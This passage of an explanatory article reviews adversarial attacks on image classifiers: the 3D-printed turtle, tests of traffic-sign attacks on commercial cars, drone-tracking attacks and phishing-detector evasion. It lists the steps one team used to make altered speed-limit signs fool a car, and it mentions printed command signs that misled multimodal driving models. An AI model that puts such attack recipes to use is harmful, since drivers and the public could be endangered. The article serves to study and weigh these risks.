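where *x* is the object's original surface colouring, *x*′ is the altered colouring, and *t* is a randomly chosen view, including the lighting and camera noise. P is the probability that the network gives to the attacker's chosen label, and λ sets how heavily visible changes count against a solution.

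Suppose there are only two views and two classes. With pattern A, the target class leads by 8 logits from the front but trails by 4 from the side. With pattern B, it leads by 1 in both views. Pattern A has the higher average lead, but its average log probability is −2.01, compared with −0.31 for pattern B. The search therefore selects pattern B, which works in both views, even though pattern A works much better from the front.

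For solid objects, the researchers included 3D rendering in the search. Each pixel of a rendered view is a weighted sum of the object's surface colours plus a constant, so the slopes for the pixels are easy to convert into slopes for the surface colours. They altered ten 3D models, using 20 target labels for each, to make 200 altered objects. Inception-v3 labelled the unaltered objects correctly in 68.8% of random views and the altered ones in 1.1%. It gave the altered objects the chosen wrong label in 83.4% of views.

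They then printed an altered turtle and an altered baseball in colour, after adding the printer's colour errors and stronger lighting changes to the range of views. In 100 photographs of each object, the network classified the turtle as a rifle 82 times and correctly twice. It classified the baseball as an espresso 59 times and correctly ten times. It classified unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time.

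An attack that must work from a wider range of views generally needs a larger perturbation. The rendered objects were changed about a hundred times as much per pixel as flat images whose perturbations had to work only under modest rotation, scaling and noise. *The Outline of Deception* (2025), which describes an attack on traffic signs, also notes that physical attacks typically need much larger changes than digital ones.

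The turtle shows that one object can mislead a classifier from nearly every side. However, the attackers had full access to Inception-v3, and the network only had to name a single object in the picture. A car, by contrast, has to find a sign in a street scene, and the attacker doesn't have the weights of its software.

### Four commercial cars

Researchers had mostly tried their attacks on academic sign-recognition models until *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) tested published attacks on four commercial vehicle models. The attacks were meant to keep the car from detecting a sign. The study tried 30 combinations of sign, attack, surrogate model and vehicle, with three runs each, and 28 had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the papers that introduced the attacks.

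Both exceptions affected one car's recognition of stop signs. Two of the six attack set-ups tried on it hid the sign in all three runs. A product can therefore fail every time against some attacks even when the average failure rate across products is low.

The researchers ran each combination only three times. At the 95% confidence level, three successes are compatible with a true success rate as low as 37%, and three failures with one as high as 63%. The researchers also drove at only 5 miles per hour in sunny weather. They had to re-implement the attacks, so some failures may come from differences between their versions and the originals.

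The drop from 51.6% to 6.67% could also have more than one cause. The models in the commercial cars are unknown, so the attacks had to transfer from a surrogate model, and a car does more with a camera image than run a model on it.

### How a memory for signs changes the odds

One such difference is a memory for signs, which the researchers found in three of the four cars. These cars keep a detected sign in memory even if the camera then loses sight of it. An attacker who wants to hide a sign therefore has to prevent detection throughout the approach, while one who wants to create a false sign may need only a single detection.

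Suppose the car checks for signs at *n* successive moments, and an attack succeeds at each with probability *p*, independently of the others. Then

chance of hiding a sign throughout = *p*ⁿ

chance of creating a false sign at least once = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If an approach to a sign consists of 20 independent moments, an attack with a 90% chance of hiding the sign at each moment hides it throughout only 12% of approaches. To hide it throughout half of them, an attacker would need a 96.6% chance at each moment. An attack with only a 10% chance of creating a false sign at each moment succeeds at least once in 88% of approaches. The share of video frames in which an attack works can therefore greatly overstate the danger of hidden signs and understate the danger of false ones.

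Treating the moments as independent is a simplification, because successive camera images look much alike and an attack that works in one will probably work in the next. If all 20 moments had the same outcome, memory would make no difference, and the success rates would stay at 90% and 10%. Real rates should lie between these and the rates calculated under independence.

Developers can also trade protection against one attack for protection against the other. If the car accepted a sign only after detecting it at three or more of the 20 moments, the chance of creating the false sign would fall from 88% to 32%, but the chance of hiding the real one would rise from 12% to 68%. Neither change alters the classifier, so it remains as easy to attack as before.

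Memory only partly explains the low success rate on commercial cars. None of the attacks fooled the one car without a memory, and the car that missed the stop signs had a memory. Differences between the surrogates and the cars' own models may matter as much, but only the manufacturers can inspect those models to check.

### Other tests on products

An earlier test on a single car gave a more favourable result for the attacker. Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, altered speed-limit signs so that a car would read the wrong number. They had no access to the car's software and prepared the signs as follows:

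1. Train their own classifiers on photographs of German speed-limit signs, and compute perturbations that survive random changes in angle, brightness and size. Use only shades of grey, so that the result looks like wear or sun damage.
2. Show about 1,500 candidate signs on a television screen, photograph them from various angles and distances, and give the photographs to a different classifier.
3. Keep the roughly 100 signs that fooled this classifier in more than 90% of the views in which it read the original sign correctly.
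4. Choose a smaller set by hand, print it at full size and place the signs along a test track.

The researchers drove the car past the signs for several laps at 30 to 70 kilometres per hour. About 40% of the printed signs fooled the car, and those signs fooled it on almost every lap.

The 40% reported by Morgulis and colleagues is not directly comparable with the 6.67% from the later test. They counted an attack as a failure if the car ignored the sign, which is what a hiding attack aims for, and as a success if the recognition system froze for about a minute, which happened unexpectedly with some signs. The 40% also applies only to signs that had already passed a demanding selection, though real attackers could select signs the same way, since they need only one that works. The team had initially expected fewer than 5% of its attacks to transfer to an unknown classifier.

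*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) presents DiffSign, which creates images that look like advertising logos or graffiti to people but that a car misidentifies as a particular traffic sign. A car's memory for signs should make this kind of attack easier. The researchers report that DiffSign was highly effective against the sign-recognition systems of two leading vehicle brands. This result fits the calculation above, but the study did not compare false signs with hidden ones on the same cars, so it does not confirm that memory made the difference.

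Product design can also make an attack more damaging. *FlyTrap* (2025) describes an attack on tracking rather than classification, in which a pattern printed on an umbrella fooled three consumer drones designed to follow a person. The tracking software locked onto a small part of the pattern, so the box it drew around its target shrank. The drones reacted as if the target had moved away and flew closer. Two crashed, and the third came near enough for the researchers to fire a net at it.

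Attackers have more direct access to online image-recognition services, because these accept image files. Even so, *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* reports that attacks worked less well on real cloud services than research papers had suggested. Some had claimed success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries. But the high transfer rates to commercial multimodal models in 2026 show that some current products are still easy to fool with altered files.

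Multimodal models may also make vehicles vulnerable to new physical attacks. The Drive's *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked* describes work at the University of California, Santa Cruz, in which printed signs with written commands misled multimodal models that help control self-driving cars. Like the handwritten "iPod" note on an apple, these signs exploit a model's ability to read. According to the article, the attack does not necessarily endanger existing vehicles yet.

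### What real attackers do

Researchers carried out all these tests. To find out whether criminals use similar methods, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, 2023) searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and failures. They found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples.

Apruzzese and colleagues also obtained data from a security company whose deep-learning software detects phishing pages, which imitate the websites of banks and other firms to steal passwords. In July 2022 alone, the software passed 9,000 samples that it could not classify confidently to human experts. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data, a case of distribution shift. When the researchers examined a small selection of the rest by hand, they found simple tricks that attackers have used for decades, such as stretching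 a logo or changing the style of a company's name. They found no sign of gradient-based perturbations.

*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed supposedly real-world cases, most of them from MITRE ATLAS, a well-known catalogue of attacks on AI. In some cases, academics had attacked a production system without malice, and it was unclear who else would want to do so. Such cases show that an attack is possible, but not how often criminals use it.

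The largest collection of real attacks on image-based detectors comes from Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*. They tested detectors from the research literature on 451,514 phishing pages collected between 2021 and 2023. These detectors compare a page's logo or overall appearance with those of known brands. The researchers also examined 6,000 missed pages by hand, 1,000 for each of six detectors.

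For the four detectors that rely on logos, visible differences accounted for 35% to 76% of the misses. These differences included missing, recoloured or outdated logos, added text and pop-up windows. Outdated logos made up as many as 19% of one detector's misses and may not have been attempts at evasion.

The remaining pages had logos that looked much like the real ones. In many of these cases, the software located the logo correctly but gave it a similarity score below the threshold for a match. Ji and colleagues write that this "could indicate potential adversarial manipulation". A low score is weak evidence of manipulation, because any logo the software fails to match scores below the threshold, whatever the reason. For Phishpedia, one of the detectors, most of these scores lay between 0.60 and the threshold of 0.83, and ordinary resizing or compression could also produce scores in that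 range. To identify deliberate perturbations, researchers would need the original files or a comparison with harmless copies of the same logos.

These studies contain no confirmed case of an optimised perturbation being used in a real attack on an image classifier, though simple tricks are common. They cannot provide a reliable ratio between the two because they mainly cover phishing and count some accidental differences as evasion.

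### Why cheap tricks are often enough

Ji and colleagues also altered the logos on pages of 110 well-known brands and paired the pages with slightly misspelled web addresses. Phishpedia detected 68% of these imitations with the original logos, 58% when the logos were perturbed with PGD, 32% when they were blurred, and 11% when they were removed. The researchers used the same perturbed pages for every detector, so perturbations tailored to Phishpedia might have lowered its detection rate further. But an attacker who can evade the detector by deleting a logo has little reason to compute tailored perturbations.

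The drawback of simple tricks is that people may notice them. In a user study, *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024), participants recognised 63% of real phishing pages that used evasive tricks, compared with 51% of ordinary phishing pages. When the trick was a spelling mistake, they recognised 85%. A perturbation that people can't see would avoid this drawback, which is the main reason a criminal might want one.

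Attacks also take human time. Apruzzese and colleagues studied a 2021 competition in which teams had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries but was the last of the top teams to submit, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing instead of an optimisation algorithm. Of the 88 papers on attacks against machine learning published at the four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave any cost in money.

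Deployed systems also limit what an attacker can learn. Facebook's spam detector has four layers that mix machine learning with other methods. The first layers block large-scale activity, including the repeated queries that many black-box attacks need, and few events reach the deep-learning models at the bottom. The system does not respond immediately, so a spammer may not know which message triggered the response. These conditions make it very difficult to estimate a model's gradient from queries, even if the model itself has no robustness.

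An attacker who can put up a specially printed speed-limit sign could more simply put up an ordinary one with a different number. The perturbation helps the attacker only if human drivers must still read the original number.

### Does the gap matter in practice?

In *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, Eykholt and Ahmed (2024) argue that many published attacks poorly match real situations because the model is only a small part of a larger system. They think this mismatch has also forced developers of defences to aim for near-perfection inside the model, when other parts of the system could stop the attack. Eykholt led the development of one of the sticker attacks that researchers later re-tested on the four commercial cars. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* goes further, proposing to handle most of the risk with ordinary security measures.

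The incident record supports this view only to the extent that investigators would have recognised an optimised attack. The 9,000 phishing samples included only pages the detector was uncertain about. A well-made adversarial example would make the detector confidently wrong, so the experts would never see the page. Ji and colleagues' collection largely avoids this problem because it started from phishing addresses that security firms, banks and internet providers had reported. But they tested research detectors, and the phishers had probably designed their pages to evade other software.

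Physical attacks could be harder still to recognise. Automotive Testing Technology International describes AdvWT, a method for making attack signs that look naturally worn. In a study, 32 participants found the images almost as realistic as pictures of signs with real damage. If a car misread such a sign, an investigator might reasonably blame natural wear. Apruzzese and colleagues accept that real attackers may compute gradients without anyone being able to prove it, and call for research on detecting adversarial examples after an attack.

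The lack of incidents may also mean that attackers have little reason to use these methods. Making a stranger's car miss a stop sign earns an attacker nothing, and a human driver can often correct the mistake. Phishing is profitable, but simple tricks still work. This does not show that the classifiers would withstand a determined attacker, and these conditions could change. A missed sign would be more dangerous in a car driving without supervision, and phishers would have more reason to make invisible changes if detectors reliably caught missing or recoloured logos.

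There is little recent evidence on whether criminals have changed their methods. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on detecting network intrusions, still states that there is no concrete evidence of real attackers using gradients, but it relies on Apruzzese and colleagues for this and includes no new search for incidents.

The record supports fixing failures caused by simple tricks and unfamiliar images first, because they are happening now. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) argued that unsophisticated attacks are more probable than optimised ones and just as hard to defend against. Testing against optimised attacks as well is most justified where a single failure would do serious harm, the attacker can practise on a copy of the product, and people must not notice the change. A car maker can't rely on the low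 average across four vehicles, because the owner of the one that missed the stop sign could not have known that it would be theirs.
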